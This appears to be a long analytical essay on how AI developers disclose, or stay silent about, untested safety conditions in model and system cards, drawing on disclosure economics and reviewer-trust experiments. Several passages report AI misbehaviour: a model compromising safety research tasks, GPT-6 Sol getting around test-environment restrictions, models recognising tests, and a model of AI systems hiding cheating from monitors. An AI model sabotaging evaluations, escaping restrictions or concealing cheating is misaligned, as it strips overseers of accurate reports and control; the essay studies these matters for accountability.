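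Charnock and colleagues propose questions under four headings: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. One question is "How have you stress tested your safeguards?", with the example of whether the developer has explicitly tested if the model can consistently fool its monitors. A developer that hadn't tried this would have to answer no, so the question can reveal an untested behaviour that a request for results would miss. They accept that detailed answers could help competitors, or help attackers and misaligned models evade the safeguards. They suggest publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders.

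In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for outside audits. These range from the first level, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the fourth, where auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The researchers recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the top two not yet feasible.

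The level matters for untested behaviours because an auditor with access to internal records could tell whether the company never ran a test or ran it and withheld the result. The proposal would also attach "explicit assumptions and validity conditions" to every finding, and withdraw a finding automatically when a key assumption no longer held. For example, if an auditor assumed that customers would write only in English, the finding would be withdrawn when the company opened the product to Spanish speakers.

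### Which conditions the texts name

| Condition | EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 and Annex IV | EU code, safety and security chapter | SB 53 transparency report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrency | Not named. Article 15 mentions faults from interaction with "other systems". | Lists "parallelisation" and interactions with other AI systems as possible sources of risk | Not named |
| Hostile input | Named in Article 15 | Named. Tests of safeguards must include "adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks. | Not named |
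| Load | Not named. Article 13 requires the hardware resources needed. | Lists the number of users as a possible source of risk | Not named |
| Language | Not named. Article 13 mentions groups of people and input data. | Not named | Requires supported languages, not tested ones |
| Model drift | Consistent performance over the lifecycle, and a monitoring plan | Named through monitoring and required updates | Requires a report for each new model |

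The EU texts are most specific about hostile input and drift. The code lists parallel use and user numbers only as factors to consider when identifying risks, so a developer could consider them and still run every test with one user at a time.

The AI Act mostly covers concurrency, load and language through general terms such as "robustness". A company could support a claim of robustness with hostile-input tests alone, or with tests of how the system handles damaged files. So a reviewer who reads that a system meets the robustness requirement still has to ask which conditions the company tested.

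## What do published AI safety documents disclose?

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang and colleagues, 2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Developers filled in the section on training most often, and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often.

Those cards predate today's models. Chae and colleagues took the 500 most-downloaded open models on January 11, 2026, and searched their cards for safety-related words. Of the 500 models, 498 (99.6%) had a card and 376 (75.2%) had some safety-related content, leaving 124 with none. Words about information security were the most common, appearing for 288 models, followed by words about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers (256) and harmful bias (183).

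Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety keywords developers used when documenting their models. The developer's identity mattered more. Meta and Google used many safety terms, while Alibaba used few in its Qwen model cards.

Keyword counts cannot show whether a developer disclosed a gap. Suppose a search finds the words "prompt injection" in a card. They could come from any of these sentences:

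- "The model resisted 294 of 300 prompt injections."
- "We have not tested the model against prompt injection."
- "The model may be vulnerable to prompt injection."

The search counts all three the same way, although the first gives a result, the second discloses a gap and the third does neither. The share of cards that disclose a safety gap could so be far below 75.2%. Chae and colleagues give a reason to expect this: they found that safety sections often rely on warnings such as "may generate harmful content", without describing the tests, the failures or the attacks that weaken the model's safeguards. They did not count how many cards had this problem.

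They also found that developers rarely disclose in any standard way whether a model was trained on another model's outputs. Without this information, a reader can't tell where the model's refusals came from, or whether test results for the other model are relevant.

### Three detailed reports from spring 2025

The largest developers publish much longer documents. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compares the documents for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, the reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge.

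Two researchers scored most of the tests independently, and a third helped settle disagreements. They sent each company's safety team a summary and considered any objections before finalising the scores. At most 23 of STREAM's 28 criteria apply to any one test, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading.

| Report | Criteria at least partly met for the best-documented test |
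|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Thoroughness also varied within a single report. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria for one test of o3 but only 8 of 22 for another. If a developer had copied the best practice from all three reports, it would have at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, including eight fully. No report even partly met the other seven. For example, none included a sample question, a full account of how the testers tried to get the model's best performance, or concrete conditions that would overturn the developer's conclusion.

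The o3 report shows how a test result can mislead readers who don't know which version of the test the developer skipped. OpenAI used a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer from several options. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, so o3 seemed no better at virology. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran its recommended version, in which the model must find every correct answer. On that harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated which version it used and could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which came out after the report. But a reader without specialist knowledge would not have known that a harder version might reveal an improvement.

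Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how it compared with people. When researchers added published scores for human experts, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one of the six tests than the model had.

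All three reports came out before STREAM existed, so the scores don't show that anyone ignored it. The researchers also chose comparatively detailed reports. Some other companies had published no report for their main model, or too little to compare, so the industry was probably less open than these scores suggest.

### Bad results under a reassuring headline

The research institute Simula compared the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises the findings. The researchers assessed the documentation but did not test the models.

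The Simula researchers' sharpest criticism is that Anthropic published declines in safety quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. The UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test its own behaviour. The model had also become worse at blocking prompt injection and at handling conversations about self-harm.

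A reader who reached the right page would have learned about these known limitations, so the criticism is about emphasis, which is partly a matter of judgement. The "seven times" figure is hard to interpret because Simula's summary doesn't give the underlying rates.

Two other findings concern missing information. Anthropic had added a background safeguard that reduces the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly notifying users, so a user who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model lacked the ability or the safeguard had been triggered. Anthropic had also stopped disclosing some details about *contamination*, which occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data and inflate its score.

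Even so, the researchers found that, in the cards they reviewed, Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about contamination and about how its models compared with competitors'. They found declines in safety in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 too. Outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because these depended on internal software, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. The researchers describe this as common across the industry.

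### Hostile input and long conversations in three recent cards

On September 1, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22. OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on October 7.

The comparison below uses the executive summaries of Anthropic's two cards and the section headings of the Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 cards, which a busy reviewer is likely to read first. The GPT-6 scores come from Bao Yilong's (鲍奕龙) article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. A missing heading doesn't prove that no test took place, because a card can describe a test without giving it a heading and a developer can run a test without publishing it.

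| Card | Hostile input | Conversations with several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Test reported. Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of indirect prompt injection. | Test reported. Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5, with some differences. |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Test reported. The model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. | Test reported. The model improved on biological weapons and got worse on surveillance and influence operations. |
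| GPT-6 Sol | Test reported. The model scored 97.13% on indirect prompt injection. | Test reported. The model resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every level of attacker effort tested. |

Both developers report tests of hostile input and of conversations with several messages. The summaries and headings don't give the length of those conversations, so a "multi-turn" test could have stopped after two or three messages. Length matters because, in Salmani and Lewis's experiment, models' 51st replies were unsafe more often than their sixth.

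Anthropic's claim about Opus 5.5 also covers only "every prompt injection evaluation we report", which leaves open whether the company ran others.

### Language, concurrency, load and drift

The Fable 5.1 card has more than 200 pages and a detailed table of contents, so its headings are a fair guide to what Anthropic chose to emphasise.

| Condition | Closest heading in the Fable 5.1 card | What the heading leaves open |
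|---|---|---|
| Language | "Multilingual performance", in the chapter on capabilities | Whether Anthropic tried harmful requests in languages other than English |
| Concurrency | "Multi-Agent", also in the chapter on capabilities | Whether agents working at once could overwrite each other's data |
| Load | None | Whether the safeguards keep up when the servers are busy |
| Model drift | "Internal deployment monitoring" | Whether behaviour changes in the months after release |

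The tests under the language and multi-agent headings measure ability. But a model that answers exam questions well in Hindi may still comply with harmful requests in Hindi that it would refuse in English. Anthropic also writes that "Output quality varies by language", but this is true of nearly every language model and doesn't identify any weak languages.

Anthropic's cards do a good job of helping customers anticipate what will change when they switch from an older model. For example, the summary of the Mythos 5.1 card discloses that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. However, a card published on release day cannot report how the model behaves six months later.

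The same summary explains that the safety instructions in the system prompt on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, improved the results. Companies that build products on the model write their own instructions, so they would have to test the model with those instructions to know whether the better results apply to them.

### Gaps that developers state openly

METR (2026), a summary that Anthropic printed in the Opus 5.5 card, is one of the clearest examples. METR tested the model over 10 business days to judge whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It stated that it had not tried to verify whether Anthropic complied with the thresholds in its own policies, or to assess the model's *alignment* (whether it pursues the goals its developers intended). Readers can therefore see that METR's findings are not a general approval of the model.

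METR also disclosed that it worked under an unpaid agreement and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. Reviewers can consider both facts when judging how independent the summary is.

Anthropic clearly discloses a testing gap in its summary of the Fable 5.1 card. It tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 trained without the usual refusals could run an online influence campaign. The model scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models and the targets were simulated people. This amounts to "partly tested", since the model was not tested on real people.

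OpenAI's *GPT 5 6 August Updates* usefully discloses the reasoning settings used in its tests. It explains that the company ran its safety evaluations at the lowest setting available to users, because most use is at that level, and its capability tests at the maximum setting. Changing how much a model reasons can change its answers, so the safety results may not apply to customers who use the maximum setting.

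OpenAI ran some later tests of GPT-6 at maximum effort. Bao reports that GPT-6 Sol got around restrictions in its test environment in 28% of cases, down from 34% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautioned that the tests left out the controls that surround the model in a real product. Real products may therefore be safer than the figures indicate. OpenAI also noted that the models increasingly recognised that they were in a test, and sometimes mistook the test's obstacles for prompt injection attacks. This makes the figures less reliable, but doesn't show whether they are too high or too low.

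Some disclosures are more general. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and revised it six days later. According to the change log, the company expanded its account of limitations to explain that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". That sentence is correct, but a developer could put it in any card. OpenAI also clarified which alignment tests it had built after training the model. This change is more informative because the model could not have learned from those tests, so a reviewer can give them more weight. The dated log also shows readers of the first version what it left out.

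Developers also reveal gaps in their testing when they fill them. In the August document, OpenAI said it was including dedicated evaluations for users under 18 "for the first time". *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Anthropic broadened its alignment tests to cover longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. Parents or buyers would have benefited from knowing about the narrower coverage while it still applied.

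### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has also raised its published rating of the risk that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe, because it became less certain of its judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, gives the company's earlier assessment of Fable 5's alignment risk as "very low". Less than six weeks later, in the summary of the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm "low rather than very low". It kept the "low" rating for Opus 5.5.

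The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, not to worse test results for the new model. Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's main automated test of alignment, but slightly worse than Opus 5. Someone comparing it only with Mythos 5 would have expected the rating to stay the same or improve.

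A residual risk rating should work this way because it covers situations that the tests missed. An incident that reveals such a situation is a reason to change the rating, even if every test score stays the same. Anthropic also put the change and the reason for it on the first page of its summary, where readers were unlikely to miss them. But the ratings "low" and "very low" have no probabilities attached, so outsiders can't tell how much more worried the company had become.

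The Fable 5.1 card refers readers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, for a fuller discussion. Anthropic organises its argument on misalignment there as a series of claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. A section on limitations then names four ways in which the assessment could be wrong:

- The models might have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes.
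- Relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.
- Models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.
- Some misalignment might appear only in particular situations, and be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

The first of these directly challenges one of the claims. Anthropic lists "Threat modeling is sufficient" as a separate claim, an assumption that many developers leave unstated. Because Anthropic states it, a reviewer who thinks of a danger missing from the report can name the claim that the danger undermines.

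### Do longer documents disclose more gaps?

The Fable 5.1 card suggests that a longer document can disclose more gaps, but most of the extra length goes to results. The capabilities chapter takes up about 40 pages, while "Potential blind spots of our automated behavioral audit" takes up one or two and "Reliability of this alignment assessment" about four. Page counts are a rough measure, because developers also mention gaps elsewhere, as Anthropic did with the influence campaign, and because a gap takes less space to describe than a result. METR stated what it had not assessed in two sentences.

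A short system card can leave out both test results and gaps in testing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in detail, called OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 "a light read" and wrote that it lacked many things found in Anthropic's cards. That is one reader's opinion, but Simula also found Anthropic's documentation fuller than its competitors' on some points.

The subject of the gaps matters as well as their number. In the Fable 5.1 card, the headings that signal doubt mostly concern alignment, such as whether the model recognises tests, whether it hides its abilities, and whether the automated audit has blind spots. These are serious questions that a shorter card might have omitted. But a company that wants to use the model for customer service also needs to know about load and concurrency, and no heading refers to either.

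Long documents are also harder to search for gaps. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews a later Anthropic system card, which covers those two models. Mowshowitz explains that after reading so many system cards, he concentrates on what is new. That is a sensible way to read hundreds of pages, but a reader who skips familiar passages could miss the same untested condition every time, because a condition that nobody has tested in any version of a model never appears as something new.

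Some of the relevant text may also be in another document. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic presents its assessment of alignment risk partly as updates to the August report, so a reviewer needs both documents to follow the argument. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, has a change log at the front that helps readers find revisions. A similar list giving the test status of each important condition would help them find gaps in testing. Anthropic's summary for Fable 5.1 already runs to four pages, and six lines on hostile input, language, concurrency, load, drift and long conversations would barely lengthen it.

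## Why would a developer stay silent, and do reviewers see through it?

When a system card doesn't mention load, the developer may never have tested the system under load, or may have tested it and disliked the result. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly with ordinary products. A seller who knows something about a product's quality can legally stay silent but can't lie, and the buyer has to decide what the silence means.

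### If buyers assume the worst

Suppose every developer has measured the share of attacks its chatbot resists, and every score from 0 to 100% is equally common. If nobody published a score, buyers would expect the average, 50%, so a developer that scored above 50% would gain by publishing. Once all of those have published, the silent developers' scores run from 0 to 50% and average 25%, so everyone above 25% gains by publishing too. The average among those still silent then falls to 12.5%. This process, which economists call *unravelling*, continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has no reason to publish.

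Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses boxes of apples to show why buyers should assume the worst when a seller stays silent. Buyers can see that a box can hold up to 100 apples. If the label reads "at least six", they should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If the box has no label, they should assume it is empty. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, similarly concludes that buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

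If this held for AI, reviewers could treat every blank as a failed test, and developers with good results would fill in the blanks without a law requiring it. But the argument assumes that sellers can't lie, that publishing costs nothing, and that buyers know the seller has the information. The third assumption often fails for AI because the developer hasn't run the test, whereas Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples.

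### When the developer may not have tested

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their firm's future earnings. Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, cover one of Dye's models, in which some managers have no information and outsiders can't distinguish them from managers with bad news.

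The effect is easy to calculate for a simple case. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and half of developers have tested their product. Those with a result below some threshold *t* stay silent, along with everyone who hasn't tested. The untested products have an average quality of ½, and the hidden results average *t*/2. The average quality of all silent developers' products is therefore

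(½ × ½ + ½ × *t* × *t*/2) / (½ + ½ × *t*) = (1 + *t*²) / (2 + 2*t*).

A developer whose result is exactly *t* does equally well by disclosing it or staying silent, so *t* must equal the average result that buyers expect from a silent developer. This gives *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, so *t* is about 0.41.

Out of 1,000 developers, 500 haven't tested, 293 publish a result and 207 hide one. About 29% of the silent developers (207 of 707) are therefore hiding a poor result. Buyers value all the silent developers' products at 0.41, although the average quality is 0.21 for those with a hidden result and 0.50 for those that were never tested. The developers that hide poor results thus lower the value buyers place on untested products.

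The proportion of silent developers that are hiding a result depends on how many developers have tested. If a share *u* haven't tested, the same calculation gives a proportion of 1 − √*u*.

| Developers that have tested | Results they hide | Silent developers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Below 0.49 | 5% |
| 50% | Below 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | Below 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | Below 0.09 | 90% |

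The percentages are only illustrative, because real quality isn't spread so evenly. But the pattern still means reviewers should be more suspicious of silence about a test that nearly every developer runs, such as one for hostile input, than of silence about a test that few developers run. They shouldn't assume the worst every time, because, as *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out, a silent seller may have nothing to disclose.

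### What a duty to state test status would change

In Dye's model, according to Smith, an uninformed manager "has no means to credibly convey this". A compulsory line for test status would provide one. The 500 untested developers would write "not tested", and buyers would value their products at 0.50. The 207 with poor results would have to publish them or write "tested, result withheld". Buyers would know that a result existed, and unravelling would start again among those developers.

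This works only if falsely writing "not tested" is risky. Otherwise the 207 would write it too, and buyers would be no better informed than before. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, describe a similar problem in drug trials. A public register can show that a company ran a trial, but their earlier work found that this does not stop selective reporting. Because trials can end inconclusively, a company with a bad result can keep quiet and look like one that learned nothing. A database of results works better in their model because a company that learned nothing can prove it. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent might be test logs that an outside auditor can search.

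### A guessing game about silence

In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested how people respond to silence when they know the other side has the information. In the main sessions of the working paper's 2018 revision, 324 people, mostly undergraduates, played 45 rounds of a game in pairs. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could report it truthfully or say nothing. The other, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

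If unravelling worked perfectly, senders would report every number except perhaps 1, and receivers would guess 1 whenever a sender stayed silent. Senders reported 4 and 5 more than 90% of the time and 3 more than 80% of the time, but they reported 2 only 44.5% of the time and 1 only 11.0% of the time. Receivers weren't suspicious enough when senders stayed silent.

| Version of the game | Average guess after silence | Average number actually hidden |
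|---|---|---|
| No feedback, same role throughout | 2.24 | 1.73 |
| No feedback, roles assigned afresh each round | 2.28 | 1.80 |
| Feedback each round, roles assigned afresh | 1.90 | 1.68 |
| The same version with feedback, last 15 rounds only | 1.50 | 1.46 |

Without feedback, a sender with a 2 did slightly better by staying silent, because receivers guessed above 2 on average when a sender stayed silent. Senders knew this and estimated the guesses almost correctly. Many people played both roles, so the group that used silence skilfully as senders also trusted it too much as receivers.

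When receivers learned the secret number after every round, they had almost stopped overestimating by the last 15 rounds. Jin and colleagues also tried multiplying the payoffs by ten and showing players how often senders had reported each number in earlier rounds, but neither had a significant effect. With the larger payoffs, receivers lost about as large a share of their possible earnings as before.

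Receivers also varied widely around these averages. Most came close to either allowing fully for the senders' motives or ignoring them. The journal version, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), therefore concludes that "many" receivers, rather than receivers in general, were insufficiently sceptical.

### Would expert reviewers do better?

Professional reviewers have some advantages over these players. They know which tests are standard, can compare one developer's document with another's, and can sometimes ask questions. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case noticed that it lacked hazard analyses and avoided guessing why. A buyer might have much less time than the three months they had, perhaps only an afternoon to compare five chatbots.

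Reviewers get less feedback. Jin and colleagues expect voluntary disclosure to work well for qualities that buyers notice quickly, such as whether a cereal is crunchy, and less well for the cleanliness of a restaurant's kitchen. Safety documents are more like the kitchen, because a reviewer who overlooks a blank about Spanish may learn of the problem a year later, or never. Higher stakes didn't make the players more careful, so the seriousness of AI safety may not make reviewers suspicious either.

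The results are also harder to apply to AI documentation because every sender in the game had a number to report, so receivers could safely assume that silence was a choice. A reviewer who made the same assumption would treat every untested behaviour as a hidden failure. In the worked example, the correct value for a silent developer's product is 0.41, not 0.50 or 0. The experiment gives reason to expect that reviewers won't be suspicious enough, but it can't show how large the error is among professionals.

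Reviewers could create their own feedback by recording what they assumed about each blank, then asking the developer and comparing the answers with their assumptions. This would be closer to the round-by-round feedback that helped the players than a general warning that developers leave things out.

### A duty to disclose can discourage testing

So far we have assumed that a fixed share of developers test, but developers can choose not to. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that, paradoxically, a seller will decline to test only if the law requires it to disclose what it learns.

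In the worked example, if disclosure is voluntary, a developer that doesn't test gets the value of silence, 0.41. A developer that tests can publish a good result and hide a poor one, so it gets 0.41 or its result, whichever is higher, which averages 0.59. Testing is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than about 0.17 on the same scale. If developers must instead disclose every result, and buyers trust the words "not tested", an untested product is worth 0.50. Testing could raise or lower that value, but the average is still 0.50, so a developer that cared only about buyers' opinions wouldn't pay for the test.

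A duty to state test status therefore lets reviewers tell developers with hidden failures from those that never tested, but it also makes developers more comfortable not testing. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) reaches a similar result for product safety. Consumers do better when firms must disclose what they already know, but firms gather more information when they can keep bad news to themselves, so voluntary disclosure could be better for society overall.

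Dahm and colleagues added inspectors and fines. In their model, stricter enforcement leads firms to hide fewer bad results but also to look for less information. This is partly because the public thinks better of a silent firm when inspectors who usually catch concealment have found nothing, so the firm has less to gain from a test. Dahm and colleagues give an example in which it is best to leave some concealment undetected, and they show that the largest possible fine may not be the best one.

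They found that enforcement still left society better off in most of the examples they explored. They also describe what can happen without it. Merck withdrew its arthritis drug Vioxx in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes, and it later emerged that the company had failed to warn of the dangers earlier.

These models leave out some reasons to test. AI developers test to find faults they can fix, and a company that has to pay for wrong refunds wants to know about them regardless of what it must publish. The disincentive to test is probably strongest when the results would embarrass the developer without helping it improve the product.

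### Two ways to keep developers testing

A regulator could require the test itself. Developers then couldn't protect themselves by remaining ignorant, and a duty to disclose would no longer discourage testing. This suits conditions that a regulator can name in advance, such as hostile input. It's harder for the many conditions that matter only to some products, because the regulator would have to choose which ones to include.

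The regulator also needs a credible penalty. Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, notes that drug companies often don't carry out the studies that regulators request after approving a drug. Herresthal quotes a critic who said that the US regulator could respond only by taking the drug off the market, which would often be bad for patients.

The alternative is to let developers skip a test but make them disclose that they did. Whether this encourages testing depends on how reviewers respond to "not tested". In Herresthal's model, a company can test a product before a regulator decides whether to keep it on the market. If the regulator leans towards withdrawing it, the company has nothing to lose by testing. If the regulator leans towards keeping it, a company with much lower safety standards than the regulator's may stop testing early, because further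 evidence might change the regulator's mind. Even the regulator can then do better if the company can test in secret, because the company will still act on results that alarm it.

The worked example fits this reasoning. A buyer who insists on a quality of 0.6 will reject an untested chatbot with an expected quality of 0.5, so testing gives the developer a 40% chance of making the sale. A buyer who accepts 0.4 will take the chatbot untested, so testing gives the developer a 40% chance of losing the sale.

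Disclosing that a behaviour is untested therefore works best when it puts a burden on the developer that testing can remove. The refund chatbot's list requires a clerk to approve every refund in a chat with an uploaded file until the shop tests the chatbot with such files. Paying the clerk gives the shop a reason to run the test. Without this requirement, the shop could leave the entry at "not tested" for years.

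### Attackers and lawsuits

A developer may worry that attackers will use an entry such as "we have not tested Icelandic" to decide where to start. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes a similar problem with publishing attack prompts, which can make misuse easier and let developers train their models on the test. It recommends publishing overall results and giving the detailed evidence to affected organisations and authorised reviewers.

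The same division can work for gaps in testing. A public entry can state that some languages are untested, while the developer tells a regulator which ones. The developer can also restrict the untested feature before publishing the entry. Keeping the list of languages secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can try an untested language such as Icelandic in a few minutes without reading any document. Secrecy matters more for weaknesses that take skill to find.

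*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that contracts for outside evaluations should at least require the developer to disclose that the evaluation took place, with its purpose and dates, even if they let the developer block the findings. Readers could then ask why the findings were not published. Without such a rule, an outside evaluator's silence may also be the developer's choice. None of the 12 safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed included a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

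Lawyers may object that admitting a gap could help someone sue, particularly if the developer wrote "not tested" and did nothing about it. But silence is a poor defence if a court can demand the records. Schroeder, Weiler and colleagues (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety*, explain that under the EU's new product liability rules, if a company defies a disclosure order, its product is presumed defective unless the company rebuts this. A dated entry with a restriction at least gives the company evidence that it noticed the gap and acted.

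### Rivals

Competitors read safety documents too. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration ended a reporting exemption for some medical devices and released 6 million problem reports that the public had not seen. In *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, Kao and Cunningham (2026) found that innovation in the affected markets then fell by 17%, mainly because firms reacted to information about their competitors' products. Firms may have dropped worthwhile projects as well as bad designs.

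A warning can also reveal how far ahead a developer is. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. The announcement helped people defend their systems but also showed competitors what Anthropic had built. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, November 2026) models this kind of choice, with a laboratory that finds evidence of a danger and decides whether to warn the public. If it does, defenders reduce the risk of an accident, but a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and rush its own research, which raises the risk. Advanced laboratories have more to lose from a faster rival, so they stay silent more often. Ding gives a numerical example in which an outside body rewards laboratories for reporting.

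| | Moderate reward | Larger reward | Moderate reward plus a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report a danger they found | 18% | 33% | 31% |
| Other laboratories that report a danger they found | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | 61% | 100% | 8% |
| Change in accident risk, in percentage points | −0.02 | +0.08 | −0.16 |

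The larger reward produces more warnings but makes an accident more likely, because the rival always speeds up. The confidential channel works much better, even though it reaches fewer defenders, because some advanced laboratories use it and the rival responds to fewer of the remaining public warnings. The table shows only what could happen, because Ding chose the inputs for illustration. Without outside rewards, voluntary warnings always reduce accident risk in the model, provided that a laboratory's only benefit from warning is a lower risk of an accident it would share.

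The argument is weaker for untested behaviours. A rival learns almost nothing about research progress from "We have not tested our safeguards in Yoruba." It learns more from "We have not tested tasks that run for more than a month", which suggests that the developer has a model capable of such tasks. A developer could give an entry like that to a regulator in confidence.

A simpler commercial worry is that a competitor will quote the list of gaps to customers. A shared form helps because the competitor has to fill in the same lines, so customers can compare the two lists.

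### Cost and oversight

Even a small publishing cost can stop unravelling before it finishes, a case Smith's slides also cover. If every developer has tested and publishing costs *c*, the developer at the threshold *t* must gain exactly *c* by publishing. With quality spread evenly from 0 to 1, *t* − *t*/2 = *c*, so *t* = 2*c*. If the cost is 0.05, every developer with a result below 0.10 stays silent. A standard form with a few fixed choices reduces the work of writing an entry, but not the work of deciding which conditions belong on it.

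Some developers leave out a condition because nobody thought of it. Fixed questions can correct this, but readers' suspicion can't, because the developer isn't choosing to stay silent. The list that Reuel and colleagues compiled for evaluators includes questions about whether anyone tested earlier versions of the model without reporting the results, and which legal or strategic constraints limited publication. An evaluator who had forgotten about an unpublished test would have to think about it, and one who wanted to hide it would have to leave a visible blank or lie.

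Forms also allow "safetywashing", in which a company looks safe by disclosing things that do little for safety. Chae and colleagues discuss this problem and suggest supplementing model cards with outside audits, checks by hosting platforms, and community-run benchmarks.

### When penalties reward concealment

A regulator might try to end silence by punishing developers for the gaps it finds. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, also from November, shows how penalties can backfire in a different setting, the training of AI systems. In Hochberg's model, an AI system can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way, or report that a task is impossible. It loses its reward whenever a monitor catches it cheating. Concealed cheating then pays better than open cheating if

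(chance of catching open cheating) − (chance of catching concealed cheating) > cost of concealment,

with the cost measured as a share of the reward. If the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating, concealment pays whenever it costs less than 60% of the reward. Adding a fine makes the advantage larger. The monitor reports fewer problems, and the developer may think the cheating has stopped.

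Hochberg finds that two other responses can avoid this. One is to remove whatever rewarded cheating, for instance by repairing a faulty test. The other is to reward the system for honestly reporting that it can't do a task, and to check some of those reports so that it doesn't give up on tasks it can do.

The model applies to companies only by analogy, since managers can plan ahead and worry about their reputations. Still, a regulator that fined developers for gaps listed in their own documents would mostly punish the candid ones. Scoring systems such as STREAM, which give credit for admitting an omission, are closer to Hochberg's reward for honest reports and need the same kind of check. An auditor could pick ten entries marked "not tested" and search the developer's test logs for each condition.

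## Does admitting a limitation raise or lower trust?

Suppose a buyer assumes that the refund chatbot's 2% error rate applies to every language, and then reads "We have not tested the chatbot in Spanish." The buyer now guesses 10% for Spanish and trusts the system less, but may trust the document's author more for volunteering something unflattering.

Whether the buyer's trust is now better calibrated depends on the chatbot's true error rate in Spanish. If it is 12%, the new guess is much closer than the old one, but if it is 2%, the old guess was right. An experiment that only asks people how much they trust something can't distinguish these two cases. Most of the available experiments also come from fields other than AI.

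### A warning about a skin-cancer classifier

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment on an AI system. In October 2025, a representative sample of 418 UK adults judged a system that looks for melanoma in pictures of skin lesions. For each lesion, participants saw the system's melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. Each participant read one of five introductions and then rated 15 cases.

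| Introduction | What it contained | Average trust in the predictions (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal information | No example predictions | 67 |
| Confident examples | Two predictions the system was confident about | 70 |
| Unconfident examples | Two predictions it was unsure about | 71 |
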